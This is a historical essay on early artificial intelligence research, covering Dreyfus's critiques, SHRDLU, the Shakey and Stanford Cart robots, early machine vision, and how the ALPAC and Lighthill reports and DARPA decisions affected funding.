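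In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, and the program beat him easily. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, reprinted the game with Dreyfus's earlier remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that the remark was a statement of fact about existing programs, not a prediction.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) asked Dreyfus whether the chess program Mac Hack was a significant development. Papert argued that if Dreyfus said no, because the program was not world champion or did not think like a person, he had no reason to call researchers deluded, since they could hope for ordinary human competence without hoping for more. If Dreyfus said yes, Papert argued, he had misplaced the limit of what machines could do, and nobody could trust the method he had used to find it.

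This is a good objection to the claim that the boundary was near, but Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack did not refute his main argument. He described himself as a rank amateur, so the loss showed only that the program could beat a weak player. He had also argued that people and programs choose moves in different ways, and a program that wins by counting out moves is consistent with that. His main argument was about whether methods that worked in chess or logic would also work for language and everyday life, and even a win over Bobby Fischer would not have settled that question.

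Papert's other criticisms did more damage. Dreyfus had claimed that a program could not work out the meanings of words from their context, because the context consists of other words whose meanings are just as uncertain. The program would go round in a circle. Papert answered that one could equally well call this pair of equations impossible to solve:

*x* + *y* = 101  
*x* − *y* = 99

Dreyfus objected that danger in chess is circular, because whether a piece is in danger depends partly on whether other pieces are in danger. Papert replied that programmers routinely use definitions that refer to themselves. The factorial of a number *n*, for example, is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1, so a program can calculate it by working down to 0. Simultaneous equations can also be solved even though each unknown depends on the other. Adding *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* −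 *y* = 99 gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Danger may still be hard to define, but circularity alone doesn't make it impossible.

Dreyfus had also written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to 20 moves deep. Papert pointed out that this was absurd. With only five possible moves per position, there would be about 95 trillion sequences, and a computer checking a million a second would need three years.

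Papert thought it almost perverse to draw general conclusions from the failures of very small experiments, because an intelligent machine would probably need a great deal of knowledge, perhaps more than one programmer could supply with one IBM 7094. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to the optimists, since if the early programs were too small for their failures to be evidence against machine intelligence, their successes were also weak evidence for it.

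### SHRDLU and small simulated worlds

When Dreyfus expanded his case into *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence. AI researchers replied that he was attacking old programs. Bruce Buchanan complained in *Computing Reviews* that the book ignored the most recent third of the field's history, including new work on language. Researchers most admired SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd had written at MIT by 1971.

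SHRDLU simulated a robot arm and a table with blocks, pyramids and a box. A person typed instructions and questions in English. When told to pick up a big red block, the program first moved a green one out of the way. When told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were three, it printed that it did not understand which one the person meant. When asked to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, the program could work out what "one" and "it" referred to.

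The user could also add facts. In one session Winograd typed that he owned the blue pyramid and blocks that were not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. When he asked whether he owned the box, the program correctly printed "no".

Simon himself acknowledged how little the program understood about ownership. It tested whether somebody owned a thing by checking whether the thing had the label "owned". Simon thought that to understand ownership, the program would have to do things like recall how it had acquired an object, check for a receipt, or respond differently to a request to move something that belonged to it. Dreyfus replied that even this would not be enough, because owning makes sense only within a human community.

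Minsky and Papert called such simplified domains micro-worlds. They admitted in 1970 that each was a "fairyland", and that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. But they hoped to learn from micro-worlds how to deal with more realistic situations. In their example of such a situation, a girl named Janet tells another child that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. To follow this, a program needs to know about owning, bargaining, wanting, persuading, and how children compare the value of food and toys. Minsky and Papert started a list of the necessary concepts and conceded that it seemed endless at first, but they wrote that it was "only large", and that after a while new concepts would become harder to find and less necessary.

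This claim concerned the missing ratio *C*(*L*)/*C*(*s*), and they had no measurements to support it. If the programmer has to work out how each concept affects every other one, 50 concepts give 1,225 pairs to consider and 5,000 give about 12.5 million. If most concepts don't affect each other, the work might grow only about 100 times, in proportion to the list. Nobody in 1970 knew which was closer to the truth. Dreyfus was sure that the list would never be complete, because each small area of life makes sense only against the background of all the others, but he had no measurements either.

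In a 1973 grant proposal, Minsky and Papert wrote that several people had tried to extend SHRDLU but had not got very far because its details were so complex. Two years later, the same laboratory admitted in another proposal that extending abilities like SHRDLU's to larger worlds had "not proved straightforward". Winograd himself later described the programs of the period as brittle and much too literal.

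Researchers had more success generalizing a program within its own small world. Adolfo Guzman's program divided drawings of blocks into separate objects by sorting the corners into eight types, and David Waltz extended the method to shadows and cracks by adding three more types. But these techniques relied on straight edges, so, as Dreyfus noted, they were no use for curved objects.

Dreyfus was right that success in a small, tidy domain was poor evidence of progress toward general intelligence, and he saw this before most people in the field. He took the failures to mean that everyday understanding consists of skills that nobody can turn into facts and rules. But we would expect the same failures if the necessary facts and rules exist but are far too numerous to write by hand.

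### The ceiling of machine chess

Dreyfus was much less accurate about chess. In 1972 he wrote that Mac Hack had reached "a point of saturation", that it had lost all its tournament games for two years, and that the computer was "at best a class C amateur". He thought this was to be expected, given the limitations of digital computers. Five years later Chess 4.5 played at about expert strength.

De Groot, the psychologist who had recorded chess masters thinking aloud, said in 1964 that he did not have much hope of substantial improvement in chess programs. Some optimists were no more accurate. Donald Michie wrote in October 1968 that machines could already play "at championship level", two months after taking half of McCarthy's bet with David Levy.

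Dreyfus's mistake was to treat exponential growth as a limit without working out where that limit lay. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous", and asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. In chess, Deep Blue examined about 20 million times as many positions a second as Mac Hack, which is worth roughly nine more plies if each extra ply multiplies the work by six. The added depth, better software and much more chess knowledge were enough for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov without seeing the board as a person does.

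He was also wrong that a digital computer could not judge a position as a whole. Wollowski (2024) points out in *Alchemy and AI* that AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play the board game Go, evaluates positions by recognizing patterns. It learned to do this by playing against itself, so nobody had to write rules for what makes a position good.

Chess programs surpassed the limit he had predicted, but his doubts about whether their abilities would generalize held up better. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. Deep Blue, which could beat the best player in the world, could not have understood Janet's offer to trade a lollipop for a ball.

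## What seeing, moving and common sense demanded of machines

On July 7, 1966, Seymour Papert gave a group of summer workers at MIT a plan for building "a significant part of a visual system" in a memo titled *The Summer Vision Project* (1966). Programs would divide a camera's picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. In July the group was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with evenly colored faces and a plain background. In August it would move on to cigarette packs with writing on them, and then to tools and cups.

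Papert described this more modestly than people often do when they retell it as an attempt to solve vision in one summer, but his goals for August were still very ambitious. Twelve years later, Moravec's example of what vision programs could do was deciding whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft.

The memo divided the work among eleven people. One of them, Leslie Lamport, wrote up his programs that October in *Summer Vision Programs* (1966). Three years later, the group had progressed about as far as recognizing the bricks. In *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) described a chain of programs that could recognize wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks from a camera picture. But they called most past attempts to analyze scenes by computer "rather fruitless", and wrote that finding the edges of objects was "still a problem".

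The same report shows how much easier chess was. Richard Greenblatt, who had advised on the outline-tracing part of the vision project, started Mac Hack that November. He estimated that bringing it to the level of a modest club player took about six months of one person's work. More than a dozen people were working on vision. The comparison is a little unfair, because Greenblatt could build on earlier chess programs, while the vision group first had to help design a camera that a computer could use.

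### From brightness to edges

A computer represents a picture as a rectangular array of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. Moravec (1984) wrote in *Robots That Rove* that a good picture takes about a million of these numbers. Shannon represented a chessboard with 64 numbers, each of which identified a piece or an empty square, whereas a point with a brightness of 80 could be part of a cup, a table or a reflection.

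Most programs therefore began by looking for edges, where the brightness changes sharply. Suppose a white cube stands on a dark table under a lamp, and a program reads the brightness along a row of points (the numbers are made up):

| What the row crosses | Brightness on each side | Change | Edge of an object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table to cube | 20 and 80 | 60 | yes |
| One white face of the cube to the next | 80 and 76 | 4 | yes |
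| Clean paint to a spot of dirt | 80 and 70 | 10 | no |
| Lit table to the cube's shadow | 20 and 8 | 12 | no |

A program that counts every change above 5 as an edge will accept the dirt and the shadow but miss the edge between the two faces. Lowering the limit to 3 will catch that edge but still accept the dirt and the shadow, along with some of the camera's noise, so no single limit gives the right answer.

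Arnold Griffith, one of the MIT researchers, took measurements like these, with 1,000 points in each row, from three dull white cubes against a dark background. Even in a scene this simple, he found, besides the outer edges, a highlight on the front edge of one cube, the reflection of one cube in the top of another, a crack, a spot of dirt and two shadow boundaries, one of them blurred.

### Why many scenes give the same picture

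A better camera would reduce the noise, but many different scenes would still produce exactly the same picture. The brightness of a point depends on how much light falls on the surface and what share of it the surface reflects. A reading of 40 could come from white paper that reflects 80% of 50 units of light, or from gray card that reflects 40% of 100 units. Papert had answered Dreyfus with two equations in two unknowns, which can be solved, but here the program has only one equation with two unknowns, so it needs another fact.

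A picture alone also doesn't determine an object's size or distance. A box one meter wide and two meters away takes up as much of the picture as a box two meters wide and four meters away, because the width in the picture depends only on the ratio of the box's actual width to its distance.

People settle such questions with what they know about the world, and a programmer can supply some of this knowledge as assumptions. Berthold Horn wrote a program at MIT that calculated the shape of a sphere from the shading in a single picture. It assumed, correctly, that the sphere was evenly colored and that the light came from one compact source. If the sphere had had a gray stripe, the program would presumably have treated the stripe as a change in shape.

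Most earlier programs removed noise, sharpened the picture, found edges, grouped the edges into objects, and identified the objects, always in that order. Minsky and Papert blamed this order for much of the failure, because each stage passed its mistakes on to the next. If each of five stages is right 90% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 59% of the time. Also, whether a faint line is an edge often depends on what the object is, and the program does not identify the object until the last stage.

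They wanted the later stages to send guesses back to the earlier ones. Once a program has found most of a block, it can work out where the missing lines should be and check a few dozen places instead of thousands. This worked well when the program could assume it was looking at blocks. In an ordinary room, it would have to know about far more things. If it didn't know about picture frames, for example, it might treat a painted landscape as part of the room.

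### Programs that read drawings of blocks

In the early 1960s Lawrence Roberts, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that reduced a photograph of a simple geometric object to an outline drawing and then identified the object. *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972) describes these steps as two phases and adds that later projects could not separate them so sharply when the pictures were noisy.

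Adolfo Guzman's program, SEE, did only the second phase. It started with a perfect line drawing and used the corners to decide which faces belonged to the same object. A drawing of a cube that shows three faces works like this:

- In the middle, three lines meet in a Y. The program takes this as evidence linking each of the three faces to the other two.
- At three of the outer corners, the lines form an arrow. Each arrow links the two faces on either side of its shaft.
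- Every pair of faces now has two links, so the program groups all three into one object.

Where one block partly hides another, the lines usually form a T, which the program does not count as a link. If two cubes touch, a false link may join them, but the program breaks it because a single link is weaker than the double links within each cube.

The method is clever because it needs no information about light or distance, or even a description of a cube. But it depends entirely on the drawing. If a line is missing, SEE may report two objects as one, or one as two. Shadows add lines that belong to no object, and Richard Orban's program for erasing them missed some. David Waltz's later extension of the method also started from a line drawing. Making such a drawing requires deciding which changes in brightness matter, and the MIT group was still struggling to program that decision.

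### Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) began its robot project in 1966. One of its first ground rules, reprinted in Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), was to do no extensive research on vision, because existing methods were "more than adequate" for the purpose. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues recalled in *Shakey* (2017) that very little was actually available, and the team had to start its own vision research. A later project report described the project's first step toward general vision as "very small indeed".

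The team made up for this by preparing the rooms. They used only rectangular blocks and wedges, and painted them plain red, gray or white. Black would have given better contrast, but the robot's range finder needed reflected light, and red looked dark enough to the camera. Light walls, a light floor and evenly spaced fluorescent lamps almost eliminated shadows. The floor tiles had no visible markings, and a dark strip along the bottom of each wall showed where the floor ended.

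By 1971 the robot had a description of seven rooms and eight doors in about 170 logical statements, such as which box was in which room. A planning program called STRIPS used these to work out what the robot should do. For each action it had a list of what must be true beforehand, what the action makes false, and what it makes true. Here is the action of blocking a door with a box, slightly simplified:

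| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Must be true beforehand | The robot and the box are in the same room, the robot can push the box, and the doorway is clear |
| No longer true afterward | The old positions of the robot and the box; that the doorway is clear |
| True afterward | The box blocks the door, and the robot is next to the box |

STRIPS used means-ends analysis, as the General Problem Solver had. *Research and Applications*, by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, describes a task in which the robot had to block a door two rooms away. To do that, it had to be in the room with the box. To get there it had to go through a door, so it first had to be next to that door, and so on back to where it stood. The plan had five actions.

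The lists also got around a problem with Shakey's first planner. Raphael's example was a robot that crosses a room to close an open window. A program that reasons by strict logic cannot conclude that the window is still open when the robot arrives, unless a programmer has stated that crossing a room does not close windows. With 20 kinds of facts and 10 kinds of actions, a programmer might need up to 200 such statements. Researchers call this the frame problem. STRIPS assumed that an action changed only what was on its lists. This was safe in Shakey's rooms, but if there had been a cup on the box, the robot would have moved the cup along with the box, and the program would still have recorded the cup in its old place.

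Planning was slow even so. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, timed STRIPS on a PDP-10:

| Actions in the plan | Planning time without stored plans |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 min 5 s |
| 5 | 7 min 3 s |
| 6 | 9 min 42 s |
| 7 | 14 min 9 s |

STRIPS could not solve a problem that needed 11 actions until it could reuse parts of earlier plans. It then solved the problem in a little over nine minutes.

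The first version of Shakey carried out its plans without checking the results, so even a slight error could ruin a long plan. The second version checked its results as it went. In one experiment, the robot found a box in front of the door it needed, and the program sent it around through another room. This was an advance because actions in the physical world, unlike moves in a chess program, rarely go exactly as planned.

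Vision was still the slowest part. Moravec wrote that Shakey took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, and that it physically ran very rarely. He worked on a rival robot, but Kuipers and colleagues, who admire Shakey, also estimate that it probably traveled less than a kilometer in total.

### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart had a simpler planner than Shakey, but it was meant for surroundings that nobody had repainted. A program written before Moravec arrived made the Cart follow a white line on the ground, but it worked only occasionally because the camera also picked up many other high-contrast things.

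Moravec's thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980), describes his next program, which tracked points in the picture as the Cart rolled forward and used them to calculate where the obstacles were and how far the Cart had moved. It got the answer wrong 10% to 20% of the time. A 20-meter course took about 20 moves, so the chance of finishing without an error was between 1% and 12%.

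Moravec was keeping small lizards at the time. Their eyes were on opposite sides of their heads, so they could not judge distance by comparing two views. Instead, they swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He built a slider that moved the Cart's camera in the same way. When a camera slides half a meter to one side, an object two meters away shifts by about 14 degrees and one 20 meters away by about 1.4 degrees, so the shift gives the distance.

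At each stop, the program went through these steps:

1. It took nine pictures from different points along the slider.
2. It picked out small patches with plenty of detail and looked for the same patches in the other pictures.
3. It calculated how far away each patch was from how much it shifted.
4. It compared the patches with those from the previous stop to work out how far the Cart had really moved, and discarded any that did not fit.
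5. It planned a path around the obstacles and drove the Cart about a meter.

This took 10 to 15 minutes, so a 20-meter course took about five hours, which was as long as the battery lasted. The computer was often free enough only between 2 and 6 in the morning. In the last week before the laboratory moved, Moravec recorded five attempts:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Indoors, with a chair and two cardboard obstacles | Nearly perfect for about 16 meters, until the Cart reached a cluttered wall |
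| Indoors, with two overlapping rows of obstacles | Nearly perfect, but Moravec ended it early because the battery was low and other people needed the computer |
| Indoors, two false starts | The program failed to detect an obstacle |
| Outdoors | The program lost track of the Cart's position, and the Cart hit a cardboard obstacle, which Moravec moved out of the way |

The famous room full of chairs seems to have also contained a good deal of cardboard. The program never failed to detect a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed the clean white cardboard shapes about half the time because it needed patches with some detail in them. Moravec noticed the irony that plain shapes like these were the only things Shakey could handle.

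The program had more trouble outdoors because it used the sharp edges of shadows as landmarks. It ran so slowly that the shadows moved by up to half a meter between stops.

Some of these failures came from ordinary programming mistakes. Moravec later corrected the way the program estimated the Cart's position, and when he ran it again on the outdoor pictures, nearly all the position errors disappeared. He had no space to test the new version on the Cart. By 1984 his next working robot, Neptune, could cross a room in under an hour, which was five times as fast as the Cart but still very slow.

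Neither robot had an arm. At MIT, Minsky and Papert's group built an arm with five joints, each of which could bend in two directions. A program had to choose ten angles to reach a point that has only three coordinates, and many combinations would work. Like a vision program, it had too many unknowns and too few equations. The group pointed out that a person can put something on a table, turn around, and then reach back to within an inch or two of it with closed eyes, but they could find no serious theory of how people do this. They also found that for delicate work, a program had to control the force that the hand applied instead of directly controlling its position.

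### Common sense and speech

Programs without cameras or wheels had similar trouble. Minsky and Papert's 1969 report describes a mathematics program that found an error in a published table of integrals, in a formula the table's compiler could not check by hand. It also describes a program by Eugene Charniak that solved calculus problems written in ordinary English but could not solve this one: A 20-foot ladder leans against a house. Its foot is 12 feet from the house and moving away at 2 feet per second. How fast is the top moving down?

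The mathematics is easy. If *x* is the distance of the foot from the house and *y* is the height of the top, then

*x*² + *y*² = 20²

so *y* is 16 when *x* is 12. Differentiating gives *x* times the speed of the foot = *y* times the downward speed of the top. This is 12 × 2 = 16 × 1.5, and the answer is 1.5 feet per second.

Charniak's program could do calculus of this kind, but it had no information about which direction the foot was moving. People assume that it slides along level ground, so the problem does not mention this. Minsky and Papert wrote that children have organized much of this knowledge by elementary school, and that progress on it was essential to "anything like 'general intelligence'".

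Understanding speech also depends on such knowledge. Speakers leave few gaps between words, and "ice cream" can sound just like "I scream", so a listener often has to choose the words that make sense. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec wrote that programs could interpret spoken commands from a repertoire of about a hundred words. A short list makes the task much easier, because the program only has to find the closest match.

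### What a robot would need to know to clear a table

In 1984 Moravec imagined sending a robot to fetch a cup from the room behind the third door along a hallway. The second door has posters on it and the light is poor, so the robot doesn't count that door. It goes through the fourth door instead, which leads to a staircase. A person would have understood the instruction even though it did not mention the posters or the stairs.

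Clearing a table happens mostly in one place, yet it takes at least as much unspoken knowledge. Somebody who hears "please clear the table" already knows that:

- the plates and glasses should go, but the tablecloth and the flowers should probably stay;
- a half-full glass may still belong to someone, especially if that person has only gone to answer the door;
- bones go in the trash, but half a pie goes in the refrigerator;
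- a full cup has to stay upright, and an empty one does not;
- plates stack better after somebody has taken the forks off them;
- a wet glass needs a firmer grip than a dry one, but a paper cup will collapse if you squeeze it;
- there may be a knife under the napkin;
- if the sink is full, the dishes can go on the counter, but not on the stove if it is hot.

A programmer could write a rule for each of these. But most of the rules would need exceptions, and nobody in the 1970s knew how many rules there would be. The robot would also have to recognize the glass, the napkin and the pie before it could apply any of them.

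The features that made search so effective in chess are mostly missing here:

| | Chess | Clearing a table |
|---|---|---|
| What the program knows at the start | The whole position | Whatever the camera shows, and a guess about the rest |
| Possible actions | About 35 moves | Countless combinations of path, grip and force |
| Result of an action | The rules give it exactly | The glass may slip |
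| Other changes | One move by the opponent | Anyone can move anything at any time |
| Success | Checkmate | Whatever the person had in mind |
| Practice | Thousands of games inside the computer | Real dishes, some of which will break |

Uncertain results matter most in long plans. A robot that correctly predicted the result of each action 95% of the time would be right about every step of a 12-step plan only 54% of the time. A faster computer would let it consider more plans but would not by itself make its predictions more accurate.

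SRI made search work for Shakey by giving its rooms some features of chess. The team named every object they put in the model, reduced the robot's abilities to a few actions with known results, and kept nearly everything else still. The Cart could navigate rooms that nobody had prepared this way, but it planned only a path around obstacles and had to look again after every meter.

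## How disappointed expectations affected funding

Governments provided most of the money for machines that could see, listen or translate. While the results fell short, officials had to decide how long to keep paying. Their first big decision was about translation.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had supported machine translation for about ten years. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, whom McCarthy and Minsky had failed to win over in 1961.

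ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts the three agencies' spending at $19.8 million, of which $11.9 million came from the Defense Department. This spending had not produced machine translation of general scientific text that worked without human help. When Georgetown University's project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people still had to correct the results, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. In one test, people read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers 21% more slowly than human translations, and understood 29% less.

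The results had looked better ten years earlier, when a program in a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM produced sentences such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." When the committee compared four newer systems on a Russian article about space biology, one of them translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The newer systems had to translate the article as written, whereas the 1954 program had worked on simple or selected sentences. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging", and the first-step fallacy starts with results like these.

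It also argued that nobody urgently needed the machines. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month. It was also much cheaper than the Air Force's system, in which editors corrected a machine's output:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Government staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force machine translation, with editors | $36 |
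| Outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 |

(The last figure counts English words and the others count Russian ones. A translation from Russian usually has more words than the original, so the real difference is somewhat smaller.)

Machine translation research was a bad investment mainly because the machines did not work. The argument that they were not needed is weaker than it looks, because the government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and a machine that halved that bill would have repaid the cost of all the research in about three years.

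The committee wanted computer research on language to continue. Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for basic work in computational linguistics, more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. He wrote this proposal because other scientists feared that the report, read alone, would end support for the whole area. According to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, the report did end substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years, and for a long time people kept quiet about being interested in it. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

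Some sponsors had started to cut funding before the committee met. The CIA's support for Georgetown ended in March 1963. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, reduced its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962, then spent $2 million in 1964 and $0.7 million in 1965. So the report probably turned uneven cuts into general ones. Still, this is the clearest case of disappointed expectations leading to a loss of funds, because the committee compared the results with the stated goal and found they fell far short.

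### Military money after 1969

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, many Americans were worried about how much academic science the military paid for. That year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Defense Department to support basic research only if it had "direct and apparent" usefulness for a specific military function. The amendment applied to all fields, so it would have affected AI even if every forecast had come true.

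In the same year Lawrence Roberts, who had written a computer program for his doctorate that identified simple objects in photographs, became director of ARPA's information processing office. He made AI a formal program with its own budget line, so he had to justify it to the Pentagon and Congress. According to the National Research Council, funding for MIT, Carnegie and Stanford did not fall much, but ARPA now wanted interim reports and tangible results. Researchers who had been free to choose their problems felt constrained.

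Sources disagree about the date of the law. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, dates a ban on ARPA research without a direct military purpose to 1973 rather than 1969. On either date, Congress was reacting to the military's influence on universities, not to slow progress in robotics. But slow progress hurt researchers more under the new rule, because a program manager who had to name a military use could no longer defend a project by saying that it might one day lead to general intelligence.

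### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was getting more and more requests to support AI. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh wanted an American PDP-10 computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to survey the field. He had no background in AI and spent two months reading and talking to people. He finished in July 1972, and the council published the survey with several replies early in 1973.

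Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, divided the research into three categories:

| Category | What it covered | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced automation | Reading printed text, recognizing speech, translating, working out chemical structures | Respectable progress, but less than people had hoped |
| B: Building robots | Robots with cameras and hands, chess programs, simulated worlds of blocks | Very disappointing, with no good case for continuing |
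| C: Computer studies of the central nervous system | Models of vision, memory and language in people and animals | Useful, especially to psychologists |

He also called B the "bridge" between A and C. He thought that if B failed, there was no single field of artificial intelligence, and A would move toward engineering and C toward biology.

Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was that researchers had not recognized the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has to find three facts that together solve a problem. If it knows 100 facts, there are 161,700 sets of three to try. If it knows 10,000, there are about 167 billion, so a hundred times as much knowledge means about a million times as many combinations. Programs had avoided searching so many combinations only when their programmers supplied detailed human knowledge about one kind of problem.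 Lighthill concluded that specialized programs had a future and that a general-purpose one was "as remote as ever".

Lighthill used chess to test this view. The best programs played like experienced amateurs in an English county club, and masters beat them easily. He credited even this level of play to the people who had put their knowledge of chess into the evaluation function, since the computer contributed mainly speed. This was a reasonable account of the programs of 1972. But he treated speed as less interesting, and faster computers later helped greatly to make programs better than any human player.

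Robots discouraged him more. He found that telling apart everyday objects with very different shapes took a lot of computer time, and that even the hand-eye coordination an octopus can learn required formidable engineering. Experience with Shakey and the Stanford Cart supports these findings. He also speculated, less carefully, that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, though he called this hypothesis highly uncertain.

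Lighthill's survey also contains direct evidence that the forecasts did damage. Respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000. Since researchers were still making such predictions in 1972, he thought it wise to compare earlier ones with what had happened. He also wrote that inflated public claims had embarrassed most researchers, who had expected less.

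### The replies to Lighthill

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, replied that B should stand for basic research. He thought its purpose was to find general principles of intelligent behavior, and that categories A and C would run short of ideas and trained people without it. But he also wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that Britain had too few first-class researchers to make good use of a sum like £1 million at once. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label".

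Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, although the United States supported at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. Lighthill had listed McCarthy and Minsky among his sources, but according to Michie he had only read their papers. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which are equipment for testing the science of aerodynamics. He argued that this science, rather than the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of birds. The comparison is a good answer to why anybody would build a useless robot, but it depends on there being a science to test, and Michie admitted that the science of intelligence was at a primitive stage.

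McCarthy gave the best reply to Lighthill in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He wrote that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific task, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether or not people or animals do it the same way. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it.

McCarthy also answered one of Lighthill's best examples, an automatic landing system for aircraft that used conventional engineering and was safer than a human pilot. McCarthy pointed out that this system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway that somebody else kept clear. A pilot landing on a dirt strip must first find it, make sure it is not a road, and check for cows and potholes. Conventional engineers had succeeded by having other people prepare the surroundings, much as the Shakey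 team had painted its blocks. McCarthy was right that this left the harder problem unsolved, but he conceded that AI techniques were not nearly ready to drive a car either.

McCarthy also accepted part of the criticism of the forecasts. Some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about theorem proving. Others had invented general problem-solving schemes, published dates by which computers would reach certain levels, and turned out to be wrong. He asked them to express their hopes more cautiously.

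He was less accurate about chess. He thought Lighthill overrated the evaluation function and that choosing which moves to examine mattered more, but the Northwestern programmers switched to a full search in 1973. He also expected master-level play to require recognizing patterns. Neither he nor Lighthill foresaw how much chess programs would improve through faster search.

### What changed in Britain and the United States

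Lighthill recommended no specific cuts. His published survey contains no costed proposals, and he removed all his comments on particular British projects. The overview that accompanies his text online describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next large program came only after a review in September 1982.

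It is less clear that Lighthill's conclusions caused the cuts. Haigh writes that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council gave Lighthill an early steer, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) also mentions the council's concern about costs. If these accounts are right, the council was already looking for a reason to spend less and found it in the field's failures.

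Rivalry among the researchers may also have made it harder for them to defend their funding. Sutherland suggested that a new panel under the council's Science Board should fund basic AI together with formal linguistics and psychological research on cognition, which would have suited psychologists. Michie wanted the machine-oriented work to stay with the Engineering Board. He also strongly disputed Sutherland's low opinion of British AI, since he had founded its oldest group.

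The effect of Lighthill's survey in the United States is harder to judge. The National Research Council writes that it led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI program. The panel included some leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. Its findings informed George Heilmeier, who later became director of DARPA, and the agency moved money out of robotics and toward work with a military purpose. This hurt SRI most. Haigh doubts that an attack on one British laboratory could have caused a general collapse abroad, and points out that American policy was changing anyway. The timing supports him, at least for SRI, whose work on Shakey had ended in 1972, before the survey came out. Lighthill probably gave American officials an argument for something they were already doing.

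### Speech understanding

In 1971 Roberts started a program to build a computer that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted it to handle 10,000 words spoken by anybody. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for five more.

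Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to meeting the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and researchers and DARPA managers argued about whether the results counted. Some managers decided that the research program had failed, and DARPA ended it without paying for the second five years.

The researchers had replaced a wildly ambitious goal with a modest one and arguably reached it, so this case does not fit the usual story of broken promises well. They lost their funding at least partly because they and DARPA had not agreed on how to measure success. David Levy's handshake bet on chess had clearer terms than this $15 million program. When DARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984, it agreed on the tests with the researchers beforehand.

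The canceled program also produced the method that later worked for speech recognition. At Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker built Dragon, a system that used statistics on which words tend to follow one another instead of rules of English and information about the speaker. After 1975 they continued at IBM, where a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary needed about an hour to decode one sentence. In 1997 their own company sold software that took continuous dictation with a 23,000-word vocabulary. An official who judged the research by its usefulness in 1976 had good reason to stop it, but would have been wrong about its prospects.

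### What people avoided saying

An hour per sentence suggests that computers were much too slow. Moravec wrote in 1978 that people had worried about this in the early days of AI, but the field had since swept the idea "under the rug". He blamed wishful thinking, a feeling that nobody could do anything about it, and the fear that saying so would make AI look impractical and reduce its funding. He thought researchers therefore went on using weaker computers than they had to. The largest scientific machines cost around $10 million, about twenty times the original price of a PDP-10.

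If Moravec was right that the need for money kept researchers quiet about how slow their computers were, it also made their forecasts worse. Researchers who admitted that their computers were a hundred thousand times too slow would have had to promise less, and could have been asked why they did not wait for faster ones. But Moravec was arguing for faster computers at the time, and he gave no examples of researchers who had kept quiet for this reason. McCarthy openly said that existing machines were adequate, and he seems to have believed it.

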